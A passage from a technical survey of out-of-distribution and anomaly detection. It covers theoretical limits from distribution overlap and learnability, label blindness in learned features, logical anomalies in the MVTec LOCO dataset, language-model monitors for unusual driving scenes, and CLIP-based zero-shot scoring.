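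In the 2019 results, a test that checked only the length of Glow's noise vectors missed every batch of handwritten digits when the model was trained on images of clothing, though it detected nearly all batches of printed letters. A test of the coordinates' full distribution is stricter and would reject the vector of +1 and −1, but it would accept the random draw with alternating signs if it ignored the order of the coordinates. Similarly, a diffusion model that restores unfamiliar textures well might turn a photograph of an unknown animal into noise that passes whichever test the designer chose.

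## When nothing in the input or the representation marks the novelty

A well-chosen statistic can catch an input that passes every other test, but only if the data it is computed from show what makes the input new. If two species of insect look identical from above, a camera that photographs them only from above can't distinguish them, and telling them apart requires a different camera. In other cases the photograph shows the difference but the network's features omit it, so the network needs different features.

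### Overlapping inputs

Total variation distance measures how well anyone could tell two sources apart. If known inputs have density p and new inputs have density q, the distance is

TV = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

The total variation distance (TV) between two sources is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never produce the same input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (2024) uses 1 − TV to measure overlap.

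A detector with a fixed threshold flags the inputs in some region A. Its false-alarm rate is P(A), the share of known inputs in that region, and it catches Q(A), the share of new inputs there. The difference is

Q(A) − P(A) = ∫_A (q(x) − p(x)) dx

This is largest when A contains exactly the inputs that are more probable under the new source, and it then equals TV. Therefore

share caught ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

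If the distance between the two distributions is 0.2 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a detector can catch at most 25% of new cases, even if it is built with exact knowledge of both distributions.

To reach 25%, the detector needs a region that holds 25% of new inputs and only 5% of known ones. Most pairs of distributions at this distance have no such region. For example, two Gaussians with variance 1 and means about 0.51 apart also have a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, but the best detector catches only about 13% of new inputs at the same false-alarm rate. Because the bound applies at every threshold, it also limits AUROC to at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is 0.68 here.

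Overlap matters when noise, distance or a limited sensor makes a new thing produce the same measurements as a known one. A larger network doesn't help in such cases, but a second sensor might. Overlap hardly matters for clear photographs of cats and dogs, since almost no picture could equally well show either animal.

### Learning from familiar examples alone

Designers don't know the exact distribution of either familiar or novel inputs, and they have examples only of the familiar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study when a learning algorithm can still approach the best possible detector.

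Their definition starts with a set of domains, each of which pairs an ID source with an OOD source. In use, a share α of the inputs is new. The risk of a detector h is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in is its average loss on known inputs and R_out its average loss on new ones. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm, using only n ID examples, achieves an expected risk within ε(n) of the lowest risk that any detector in its class can reach. The margin ε(n) has to shrink to zero as n grows, and the same margin has to hold for every domain in the set. The designer doesn't know α, so Fang and colleagues mainly study sets in which it can take any value from 0 up to 1.

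The algorithm sees neither α nor any new input, so its expected risk follows a straight line as α changes. It can match the lowest possible risk everywhere only if that also follows a straight line:

min_h R_α(h) = (1 − α) min_h R_in(h) + α min_h R_out(h)

Overlap breaks this condition. With one known class, a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on known inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on new inputs, so the right-hand side is zero for every α. But if the distance between the sources is 0.2, even the best detector errs on (1 − 0.2)/2 = 40% of inputs at α = 0.5. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable whenever the set contains an overlapping domain and the class of detectors can bring each of the two errors to zero separately. This argument requires α to be unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of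 Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the designer knows α beforehand.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to AUROC, and the earlier Gaussian example illustrates the result. With familiar inputs from N(0,1), the best ranking for new inputs from N(2,1) is the reverse of the best for N(−2,1), and the training data do not indicate which ranking to use. The best compromise, ranking by distance from 0, reaches an AUROC of 0.855, compared with the 0.921 possible if the new distribution were known. Detection is therefore not learnable in the formal sense, although such a detector may still be useful.

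Detection can also be unlearnable when the known and new sources do not overlap. Suppose the set contains every possible pair of non-overlapping sources, and the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, a limit on flexibility that normally guarantees learnability in ordinary classification. Detection is still not learnable if every input is flagged by some detector in the class and at least one detector accepts infinitely many inputs. New cases could lie in the gaps between training examples, and no finite sample is enough to tell which gaps belong to the known source.

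For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that some architecture makes detection learnable in this setting if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Stored images technically satisfy this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7398 different images. Without assumptions about how known images resemble each other, an algorithm might need a comparable number of examples to learn which ones are familiar.

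### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Detection can become learnable if we restrict which OOD sources can accompany an ID source. Fang and colleagues consider the case where there are finitely many possible ID sources and inputs are bounded. They show that detection is then learnable exactly when, for each ID source, a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the lowest error both on ID inputs and on inputs from every possible OOD source. No detector can do this in the Gaussian example, because the sources overlap.

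Garov and Chaudhuri look instead at the shape and position of the sources. They also distinguish two guarantees. Under uniform learnability, a single sample size is enough for every domain in the set. Under non-uniform learnability, the required sample size may depend on the domain. They prove that a lack of overlap guarantees neither, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Further assumptions help to different degrees:

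| Assumption | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ between the sources | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited diameter |
| No overlap, and smooth densities for all ID or all OOD sources | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited diameter |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| No overlap, a convex ID region, and an ID density | Yes | No, even with a limited diameter |

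A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points. Smoothness helps because a smooth density has to rise gradually from zero, so a new source can put only a little probability into a narrow gap between known inputs.

The method behind several of these results accepts an input only if no new source consistent with the training data could have produced it. If a gap of τ separates known inputs from new ones, the detector accepts everything within τ of a training example. No new input is that close, so the detector never misses one. It raises fewer false alarms as the training examples cover more of the known region.

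Filling in that region can take an enormous number of examples, because in d dimensions halving τ multiplies the number needed by about 2^d, or 10^30 for d = 100. The gap also has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. In pixel space, for example, a photograph of a dog can be closer to some photograph of a cat than two photographs of cats are to each other. Fang and colleagues regard far OOD detection as learnable under suitable conditions, but in their 2024 extension they still call the feasibility of near OOD detection an open question.

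A well-trained network may place cats close together and dogs further away in its representation, creating a gap that is absent from the pixels. Whether it does depends on which information its task requires it to keep.

### A representation that omits the difference

The bound on the share caught also applies to detectors that use features, with the distance between the two feature distributions replacing the distance between the input distributions. A network can reduce this distance, even from 1 to 0, but it cannot increase it, because any test on the features is also a test on the inputs.

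Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when this happens, which they call label blindness. An input x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the training task y₁ depends only on x₁. The network learns a representation z that minimises

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term penalises all the information the network keeps, and the second, weighted by β, rewards the information the task needs. The theorem states that if z keeps everything the task needs and minimises this loss, then I(x₂; z) = 0. This is because the second term is the same for every representation that keeps all the necessary information, while any information about x₂ increases the first term.

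Suppose photographs show four people with four expressions, and all 16 combinations are equally common. Identity takes 2 bits to record and expression takes another 2. For a network that learns to identify people, representing identity alone gives a loss of 2 − 2β, while representing expression as well gives 4 − 2β. Training therefore favours leaving expression out.

Suppose anger is the new expression and the other three are known. Each person accounts for a quarter of the angry faces and a quarter of the rest, so the features have the same distribution in both groups. Whatever formula turns the features into a score, a random angry face will outscore a random face with a known expression as often as the reverse. With ties counted as half, AUROC is exactly 0.5. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector catches 5% of angry faces, even though anyone looking at the photographs can recognise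 the anger.

Yang and colleagues prove that leaving angry faces out of training doesn't itself teach the network anything about expressions when identity and expression are independent. The same people still appear equally often, so representing expressions helps with the identity task no more than it did before.

### Held-out expressions, cars and dishes

The Adjacent OOD detection benchmark tests for label blindness by randomly choosing 25% of a dataset's classes to be new and treating the rest as known. Known and new images therefore come from the same collection and can be very similar. The experiments used three random splits of each of three datasets: about 36,000 faces with seven expressions, about 16,000 photographs of 196 car models, and 101,000 photographs of 101 dishes.

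The supervised baseline was a ResNet-50 trained on the known labels and scored by MSP. Two more networks learned from the same images without labels. SimCLR learns to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture, and the other learns to recognise how far a picture is rotated. Both were scored by distances computed on their features. A diffusion model restored hidden parts of each image, and its score was the difference between the restoration and the original, measured by either perceptual similarity or squared pixel error.

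The last detector, CLIPN, uses a model already trained on images with captions, and they tried it with three scoring rules. Each cell of the table gives AUROC, followed by FPR95:

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised MSP | 0.708 / 88.2% | 0.692 / 88.8% | 0.788 / 81.1% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 0.520 / 95.0% | 0.525 / 94.0% | 0.611 / 91.6% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 0.550 / 95.1% | 0.527 / 93.7% | 0.644 / 89.3% |
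| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 0.461 / 95.8% | 0.511 / 94.8% | 0.497 / 94.9% |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 0.466 / 95.7% | 0.507 / 95.0% | 0.507 / 94.9% |
| Diffusion, perceptual | 0.547 / 94.2% | 0.538 / 93.9% | 0.529 / 94.4% |
| Diffusion, squared error | 0.553 / 94.2% | 0.516 / 94.4% | 0.525 / 94.2% |
| CLIPN, "compete to win" | 0.470 / 97.3% | 0.650 / 69.4% | 0.709 / 69.1% |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" | 0.442 / 97.5% | 0.811 / 56.6% | 0.849 / 53.9% |
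| CLIPN, MSP | 0.587 / 95.9% | 0.765 / 75.4% | 0.805 / 74.0% |

On faces, the self-supervised and diffusion methods scored between 0.461 and 0.553. Several of these figures varied by 4 or 5 percentage points between runs, so they are hard to distinguish from guessing, which gives an FPR95 of 95%. Results on cars were similar. On food, SimCLR did somewhat better but still did much worse than the supervised network.

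The supervised network had a clearly higher AUROC, but with a threshold that accepted 95% of known faces, it still detected only about 12% of faces with new expressions.

These results fit the theorem, but a probe would be a stronger test of whether the features lack the information.

CLIPN's best rule beat the supervised network on cars and food, but none of its rules did well on faces. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the captions in its training data, from which it learned connections between words and images that suited the car and food datasets but not the face dataset. Captions that name a Dodge Ram or a Caesar salad usually accompany pictures of that car or dish, much like those in the benchmark. Captions with the word "angry" often accompany pictures without a human face, such as one of a fist.

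This explanation is plausible, though it rests on a comparison of example images rather than an experiment that changed the captions. It implies that the held-out cars and dishes were probably not new to CLIPN. CLIPN's good results, like those of the models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, are therefore weak evidence about new categories.

### Imperfect compression and partial independence

The theorem describes a network that compresses perfectly, but real networks often keep information that their task does not need, as Garrepalli's probe showed. Training on an unlabelled task may also lead the network to keep the difference. SimCLR trains a network to distinguish each picture from all the others, and expression can help distinguish two pictures of the same person.

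Extending the argument from known to new expressions also requires an assumption, because training measures the loss only on known expressions. A network could give happy, sad and neutral faces the same features and still give an angry face different ones, without changing its training loss. Failure is therefore guaranteed only if the features are also unaffected by expressions outside the training range. This is likely if the features don't depend on mouths and eyebrows, but less certain if the network learned only to cancel out the variations in its training data.

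Strict independence is rare too, but weak dependence may not help much. Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to cover this case. If half the inputs are new and a detector errs on a share e of all inputs, the inequality becomes

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I

where I is the information, in bits, that the features contain about whether an input is new. With 0.1 bits, any detector errs on at least 32% of inputs, compared with 50% for guessing.

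Dependence can even raise AUROC without giving the model the missing concept. Suppose one of the four people, Anna, accounts for 40% of the angry faces and the others for 20% each, while all four appear equally often among the known faces. A detector that flags only Anna has an AUROC of 0.575, but it also flags her when she smiles and misses everyone else's angry faces.

Yang and colleagues' results on CIFAR show that unlabelled methods do not always fail on this benchmark. With a quarter of the classes held out, SimCLR scored 0.776 on CIFAR-10 with either distance score, against 0.853 for the supervised network. With the Mahalanobis distance, its FPR95 was 69.1%, slightly lower than the supervised network's 73.0%. On CIFAR-100, SimCLR scored 0.688 and 0.702 with the two distance scores, against 0.783 for the supervised network. The rotation network scored about 0.71 on CIFAR-10 but only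 0.48 on CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues suggest that SimCLR is better at learning the relevant features on these datasets and that the classes look less alike. An aeroplane and a dog differ in many ways, so a network is likely to keep some of those differences whatever its task.

Success at detecting very different images is little evidence of success on harder cases. When the known images were faces, SimCLR with nearest neighbours detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.997, but its AUROC for faces with new expressions was 0.520, barely above chance.

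### What labels add

A network trained with labels learns which differences matter. A network that has to distinguish happy, sad and neutral faces needs features for the mouth or the eyes, and an angry face may then produce an unusual combination of them. This probably explains much of the supervised network's lead. Yang and colleagues suggest adding a few labels to unlabelled methods but leave open how many would be enough.

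Training a model on labels for known classes does not guarantee that it learns the features that distinguish new ones. If the corners of the mouth are enough to separate happy from sad faces, the model may represent an angry face with lowered eyebrows and a downturned mouth as a sad one. Labels also cannot help when the camera did not record the difference.

How much it matters that a detector misses a new category depends on the detector's purpose and on whether new categories can still appear. Yang and colleagues note that if a system only has to detect that a patient has some disease, mistaking a new disease for a known one may be acceptable. If it has to name the disease, the mistake matters, and no collection made today can include diseases that appear later. A collection of Second World War aircraft does not have this problem because no new types will appear.

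## Familiar parts in unfamiliar arrangements

A detector that judges parts one at a time can miss a new arrangement of them, even when the network's features record every part correctly. An angry face, by contrast, can go undetected because the features leave out expression. Most research on new arrangements concerns factory inspection and driving, where a system may recognise everything in view and still misjudge the scene.

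### Scoring one part at a time

Many inspection systems compare small patches of an image with patches from good products. PatchCore, a standard example, stores the features of normal patches in a memory M. For a new image with patch features f_1, f_2 and so on, it finds the distance from each patch to its nearest stored neighbour, and the largest of these distances becomes the score:

s(x) = max_i min_{m ∈ M} ‖f_i − m‖

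A scratch produces at least one patch unlike anything in the memory, so the score rises. If every patch has a close match, the score stays low regardless of how the patches are combined. *Revisiting Deep Feature Reconstruction for Logical and Structural Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2024) gives this as the reason patch methods fail on faults in the combination of objects.

Scoring whole objects separately has the same weakness. Suppose a factory bottles cherry, orange and banana juice equally often and puts a picture of the right fruit on each bottle. A detector that scores the juice and the picture separately gives each a probability of 1/3, so all nine combinations get 1/9. In the training images, the three matching combinations each occur a third of the time and the other six never occur. A model of the joint density would capture that difference if it could learn it from the images.

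### A tray with fifteen pins

A good tray has 15 compartments with one pin in each. If someone moves a pin into the neighbouring compartment, one compartment is empty and another holds two pins. A detector that examines patches smaller than a compartment finds pins, dividers and bare floor, all of which good trays also contain. A larger patch could show that a compartment is empty. A program that counts pins still gets 15, the correct total.

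The broken rule is about places. If n_j is the number of pins in compartment j, a good tray has n_j = 1 for every j, and the sum of (n_j − 1)² over all compartments is zero. The checks respond differently to different faults:

| Tray | Unusual patch | Total number of pins | Σ_j (n_j − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | 15 | 0 |
| One pin bent | Yes | 15 | 0 |
| One pin missing | No | 14 | 1 |
| One pin in its neighbour's compartment | No | 15 | 2 |

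The total is a weak check on the arrangement. If 15 pins fell at random into 15 compartments, the total would always be right, but only about three trays in a million (15!/15^15) would have one pin in each compartment.

To compute the last column, a system has to find the pins and the compartments and work out which compartment each pin is in. The distance from a patch to its nearest neighbour contains none of this information.

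### The MVTec LOCO dataset

The machine-vision company MVTec released the standard dataset for such faults, MVTec LOCO (short for "logical constraints"), in 2022. A structural anomaly introduces something locally new, such as a scratch, a dent or dirt. A logical anomaly breaks a rule about which parts a product contains, how many there are or where they go, though each part may be in perfect condition.

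The dataset has 3,644 images of five products. According to Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image collections, 1,772 normal images are for training and 304 are for validation, while the test set has 575 normal images, 432 with structural anomalies and 561 with logical anomalies. The images supplied for training therefore include no examples of a broken rule.

The rules differ from product to product. The box of pushpins follows the same rule as the tray, and each juice bottle needs a label showing the right fruit. A breakfast box should contain two oranges and one apple, in any order. The screw bags hold a jumble of screws, nuts and washers. The fifth product, splicing connectors, comes in three types.

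Some of these faults have no definite location. *PUAD* (Sugawara and Imamura, 2024) gives the example of a bag with a missing screw, for which annotators marked the entire bag as the faulty region. In a breakfast box with three oranges, any of them could be the one that should have been an apple. Many detectors map how suspicious each part of an image is and take the highest value as the image's score. Sugawara and Imamura found that EfficientAD, a leading detector of this type, could miss such faults completely.

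### A local and a global branch

*EfficientAD* (Batzner, Heckler and König, 2024) combines two branches, following GCAD, the method that accompanied the dataset. In the local branch, a pre-trained "teacher" network computes features for each part of the image, and a "student" network learns to reproduce them on images of good products. Because the student's training images contain no scratches, its output differs from the teacher's on a scratch.

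The global branch is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the whole image into a short code and reconstructs the features from it. This code, the bottleneck, is too short to describe every possible layout, so training fits it to the layouts of good products. Given the tray with the moved pin, the autoencoder should reconstruct something closer to one pin per compartment, and the mismatch raises the score.

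The bottleneck must be narrow enough to discard unusual layouts but wide enough to keep the parts distinct. For the screw bags, where the parts can lie anywhere, Sugawara and Imamura show a reconstruction in which screws, nuts and washers are no longer separate objects, so the screws can't be counted. Their method, PUAD, therefore averages each of EfficientAD's features over all positions and measures the Mahalanobis distance of the result from normal images. This raised the AUROC from 0.694 to 0.811 for screw bags and from 0.890 to 0.931 for the whole dataset.

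However, averaging over positions discards information about location. Moving a pin to the next compartment should hardly change the average, so PUAD depends on EfficientAD's own maps to find that fault.

*UniSLAD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares local and global scores computed from the same kind of network. A patch memory alone reached an AUROC of 0.734 on logical anomalies and 0.903 on structural ones, while statistics of the whole image alone reached 0.911 and 0.862. The global score did far better on logical anomalies even though pooling had removed most information about position. This suggests that many of the dataset's logical anomalies change which parts are present, or how many, and are easier to detect than the moved pin.

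### Components and histograms

Other methods first divide the image into components, labelling each region as pin, nut, orange and so on. The simplest next step is to compute a histogram h, where h_k is the area or number of pieces of component k. A detector can compare h with the histograms of good products. A missing screw lowers one entry, and an extra orange raises one entry and lowers another.

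A single histogram for the whole image also ignores where parts are. Sugawara and Imamura object that ComAD, an early method of this type, specialises in the quantity of parts and doesn't cover wrong placements. CSAD (2024) uses patch histograms, which describe regions of the image separately. If each region were about the size of a compartment, the moved pin would change two of these histograms.

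The quality of the segmentation then limits the detector. PSAD, another method from 2024, learns segmentation from a few images whose parts are labelled by hand. CSAD gets its labels from pre-trained models, so it needs no manual labelling.

### Training on invented faults

Since the training images contain no broken rules, some methods create them. SALAD erases or repaints components in a map of the image's composition, then trains a network on the altered maps. Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *LogiCo*, take this approach further:

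1. A designer lists the components by name. A model that relates images to text assigns each patch to the name it matches best.
2. The method averages the features within each component and gives every patch the average of its component. This keeps the layout and removes scratches and texture.
3. During training, the program deletes components, replaces one with another, adds copies or erases parts of them. A network learns to restore the features of the original, normal image.
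4. For a new image, the distance between the restored and the actual features shows where the composition is wrong.

A second network reconstructs fine detail to find structural faults, and a third uses only the component map to find wrong quantities. Each network outputs a map of scores. LogiCo rescales the maps by their usual values on normal images and takes the highest value across all of them.

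The three networks have different strengths. Used alone, the composition network had an AUROC of 0.909 on logical anomalies and 0.846 on structural ones. The detail network had 0.753 and 0.949, and the quantity network had 0.856 but only 0.612. Together, with the composition network guiding the detail network, they reached 0.965 and 0.960.

### Scores in 2026

The comparison by Li, Yang and colleagues separates the two kinds of anomaly and breaks the results down by product. The values are AUROC, and the last two columns cover logical anomalies only:

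| Detector | Logical, all products | Structural, all products | Pushpins | Screw bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.740 | 0.893 | 0.636 | 0.578 |
| GCAD | 0.860 | 0.807 | 0.975 | 0.560 |
| ComAD | 0.877 | 0.746 | 0.890 | 0.797 |
| UniSLAD | 0.916 | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.785 |
| CSAD | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| PSAD | 0.981 | 0.916 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

GCAD does almost perfectly on pushpins and little better than guessing on screw bags. Its bottleneck suits pushpins because they have fixed places, but the contents of a screw bag are jumbled and have no typical layout to reconstruct. CSAD and PSAD, which segment components, do very well on both. ComAD also segments components but reaches only 0.797 on screw bags, about the same as UniSLAD, which does not segment them. UniSLAD has trouble with nuts that resemble washers and with small differences in screw length.

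LogiCo's score of 0.965 on logical anomalies is no higher than PSAD's, but its 0.960 on structural anomalies is higher than any in the table. With a finer segmentation, it scores 0.971 and 0.962. Differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little, though, because repeated measurements of one method vary as much. CSAD's AUROC on logical anomalies is 0.967 in its own paper, 0.926 when Zhang, Xu and Zhou reran it, and 0.977 in a third group's measurement.

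Checks for broken rules can also worsen detection where they don't apply. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) tests a detector on MVTec AD, an older collection of mainly structural faults. The detector's AUROC was 0.991 with only its patch memories switched on, and fell to 0.784 when its logical branches were added.

### Darker and smaller images

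The scores above come from images with fixed lighting and a fixed camera. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (October 2026), Efe and Temizel tested what happens when the lighting or camera varies. For each test image, they chose at random among seven options: leaving it unaltered, darkening it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrinking it by 5%, 10% or 15%. None of these changes adds, removes or rearranges a part, so they are covariate shifts. The test included normal images and logical anomalies but no structural ones.

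| Detector | AUROC, unaltered images | AUROC, mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 0.977 | 0.681 |
| SALAD | 0.964 | 0.623 |
| LogSAD | 0.892 | 0.739 |
| PatchCore | 0.754 | 0.657 |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 0.932 | 0.925 |

The two detectors that performed best on unaltered images had the largest drops in performance. LogSAD, which compares images with a memory of normal features and also checks rules based on a language model's proposals, overtook both.

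CSAD and SALAD failed for different reasons. When every image in a test had the same alteration, SALAD averaged 0.856 and CSAD averaged 0.750. SALAD's scores mostly rose together, so a good product in dim light could score higher than a faulty one in normal light. Setting a separate threshold for each condition would recover much of the loss. Separate thresholds would help CSAD less, because it became worse at distinguishing good products from faulty ones even when the lighting was constant.

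Efe and Temizel's own method begins with a person's written description of a good product. From this, a language model proposes 20 kinds of fault, such as two pushpins in one compartment, and an image editor produces each of them from normal photographs. After people have removed the failed edits, a classifier learns the normal classes G and the kinds of fault. Its score is the probability outside the normal classes:

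s(x) = 1 − Σ_{k ∈ G} p_k(x)

This method again uses an extra class for "other", divided into named faults. The classifier compares evidence for a fault with evidence for a good product. Efe and Temizel suggest, as a possible explanation, that darkness may weaken both equally. The version in the table was trained without darkened or shrunken images. With a fuller training recipe that included them, the method reached 0.949 on unaltered images and 0.941 in mixed conditions.

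The experiment used only two types of artificial alteration, and a real dim factory would also add sensor noise and uneven light. Even so, it shows that a high score for detecting logical anomalies can depend on how the photographs were taken. A detector that rejects most dimly lit trays is measuring distance from the training photographs, and the pins and compartments account for only part of that distance.

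### Traffic lights on a lorry

Driving scenes have no fixed set of parts, and no one can list all the ways to combine them. Elhafsi and colleagues, who collected the case of the lorry carrying traffic lights, also describe cars that braked suddenly because of a stop sign on a roadside billboard. They call such combinations of ordinary things "semantic anomalies". As with the lorry, the object detector is arguably right, since the billboard does show a stop sign, and the error arises when the car treats the sign as an instruction.

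Their monitor converts each camera image into text and asks a language model what could mislead the car. It runs twice a second:

1. An object detector called OWL-ViT, which can search for anything described in words, receives a long vocabulary of objects combined with phrases such as "near the road". It returns those it finds, for example a traffic light on a truck.
2. The program inserts the list into a prompt. For each object, the prompt asks whether it is a common sight, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
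3. The language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answers the questions and classifies the scene as normal or anomalous.

The prompt includes a worked example in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that the car might mistake for a green light.

Elhafsi and colleagues built 69 situations in the driving simulator CARLA. Twenty contained ordinary stop signs or traffic lights. The other 49 had a stop sign on a billboard or poster, a truck carrying a traffic light, or a strange object such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane. They compared the monitor with two conventional out-of-distribution detectors. SCOD estimates the epistemic uncertainty of the car's object detector, and the other measures a Mahalanobis distance in the object detector's features.

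| Monitor | Stop signs on billboards caught | Traffic lights on trucks caught | Strange objects caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| Language model with perfect scene descriptions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |

SCOD scored 63% on trucks because those scenes also contained ordinary perception errors. The simulated truck was an unusual model that the object detector often failed to recognise. The strange objects looked like cartoons, which probably made them easier to detect with the Mahalanobis distance.

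The hit and false-alarm rates are not comparable, because a single alarm while the anomaly was in view counted as a hit, whereas false alarms were counted separately for every half-second step. In the drives with anomalies, the language model's false-alarm rate was 12% per step. If those alarms came at random, at least one would occur in 72% of five-second intervals. Random alarms probably don't explain the hits, because the Mahalanobis distance raised false alarms three times as often in the same drives and caught only 48% of the anomalies. But the language model's overall hit rate of 92% would be lower if each step were scored separately.

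### False alarms and misses

The monitor raised a false alarm in 46% of steps at ordinary traffic lights, which would make it unusable in a city. Most of the mistakes came from the scene description. OWL-ViT sometimes labeled a real stop sign as an image of one on a billboard, and the language model then reasoned correctly from that incorrect description. With perfect descriptions taken from the simulator, the false alarm rate at traffic lights dropped to 15%.

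The language model caused the remaining mistakes. In one scene it flagged a roadside building that could block the view, though it did not flag similar buildings elsewhere. In another it classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal, with the explanation that the car should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. Changing the order of the objects in the description reversed both results. Elhafsi and colleagues also noticed that the model's explanations often followed the examples in the prompt closely instead of analysing the scene.

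The monitor cannot replace a detector of perception errors, because it reads only a list of objects and has little chance of detecting errors in that list. In ordinary scenes, the language model raised an alarm 9% of the time when the car's object detector had made a mistake and 42% of the time when the detector was right. SCOD caught 80% of these mistakes, with a false alarm rate of 46%.

A second experiment tested whether the alarms predict failure. A simulated robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while another object lay on the table, sometimes one that resembled a block or bowl. People judged every lookalike confusing, and the language model flagged 86% of the attempts that included one. But it flagged 90% of the attempts in which the robot succeeded despite the lookalike (103 of 114) and 83% of those in which it failed (113 of 136). The monitor's alarms mostly matched human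 judgments about what would confuse the robot, but they predicted its actual failures poorly.

### Twelve real failures

Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, tried the same approach on images of 12 real situations that had caused trouble for automated cars. They used four open models released in 2023 and 2024. Each model labeled the scene normal or anomalous and gave its confidence. For a truck carrying traffic lights, the models' confidence in an anomaly was 85%, 60%, 18% and 85%. For a vehicle with a life-size picture of cyclists on its back, one model gave 90% and the other three gave 10% or less.

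These figures are less informative than they seem. Loukas and colleagues report no ordinary scenes, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate, and a model that called everything anomalous would have scored perfectly. They had also added a phrase for each of the 12 situations to OWL-ViT's vocabulary, including "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", so the object detector only had to match the image with a description a person had already written. The four models are also much less capable than those of 2026, so we can infer little from their disagreements about what a current model would do with the same text.

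### Where the rule comes from

A detector can flag a misplaced pin only if something in the system favours one pin per compartment. GCAD and EfficientAD learn this preference entirely from the training images, with no written rule, so they can flag arrangements that nobody foresaw.

Training images show which arrangements have occurred, but not which others are allowed. Suppose the apple was on the left in every training image of a breakfast box. The detector might flag a box with the apple on the right because the arrangement is new, even though the box is acceptable. More images from the same kitchen would not settle whether the rule concerns the apple's position or only the number of apples.

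Stating the rule in words removes this ambiguity. Fučka and Skočaj, in *Logical Anomaly Detection using Large Language Models*, supply each product's constraints as text and have the model check whether an image satisfies them. *LogicAD* (2025) describes a system that extracts text from an image and passes it to a logic program with rules derived from normal examples. In the driving monitor, the language model supplies the general knowledge that a picture of a stop sign does not regulate traffic, and the green balloon example prompts it to look for that kind of mistake.

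In all these cases, the system already has the concepts in the working sense of the term. It can tell pins from compartments and billboards from signposts, and it uses those differences. It detects combinations that a known rule excludes or that did not appear in training. This is valuable, since the lorry with traffic lights did confuse real cars, but the system makes these discoveries using concepts it was given.

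Training such detectors on one kind of fault probably helps them find other kinds. LogiCo's AUROC for logical anomalies was 0.857 when it trained only on images with deleted components, 0.934 with only added components, and 0.965 with all four alterations. Each version was tested on missing, extra and misplaced parts, although LogiCo's detail network also contributes to these scores. Efe and Temizel acknowledge that their list of faults may not cover every real one, and they did not test separately on faults outside it.

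An object with no name in the vocabulary is a harder case. LogiCo assigns patch (i, j) to the component whose name, encoded as a vector t_k, best matches the patch's features v_ij:

G(i, j) = argmax_k cos(v_ij, t_k)

If a coin falls into a bag of screws, its patches can only be labeled screw, nut, washer or background, just as a dog could only be labeled a cat or a truck. The composition network then checks an arrangement in which the coin may be labeled a washer. The detail network might still detect the coin, but only if its surface looks different enough from the normal parts. The driving monitor has the same problem when it converts camera images to text. If OWL-ViT has no phrase for an object, it either leaves the object out or gives it the wrong name. If the name is wrong, the language model applies its knowledge of the world to something that isn't there.

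## Whether large pre-trained models recognise what they have no concept for

A component finder would not need to label a coin as a washer if its vocabulary included "coin". Models trained on large parts of the internet have names for almost anything people commonly photograph or write about, so they can often identify objects that a narrower classifier has no label for. In those cases the large model already has the concept, but if its training data did not cover an object or idea at all, it has to detect that nothing it has learned fits.

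### Comparing images with names

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, converts images and sentences into vectors that are similar when the image and sentence match. To classify a picture, a program writes a sentence such as "This is a dog" for each class and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the image. *NegRefine* (2025) defines zero-shot OOD detection as deciding whether an image belongs to any class on a list, using only CLIP and the names on the list. "Zero-shot" means that the method uses no in-distribution images, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024). CLIP may still have seen many pictures of the supposedly new classes during training.

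The simplest score, called MCM, applies a softmax to the similarities c_i between the image and the known names:

S(x) = max_i exp(c_i / T) / Σ_j exp(c_j / T)

The MCM score is the maximum softmax probability with similarities in place of logits, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the known classes are cat and dog, T is 0.01, and a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.24 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog". The fox scores 0.73, and an unclear photograph of a dog could score the same. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) criticises MCM for relying on the known labels and leaving much of CLIP's wider vocabulary unused.

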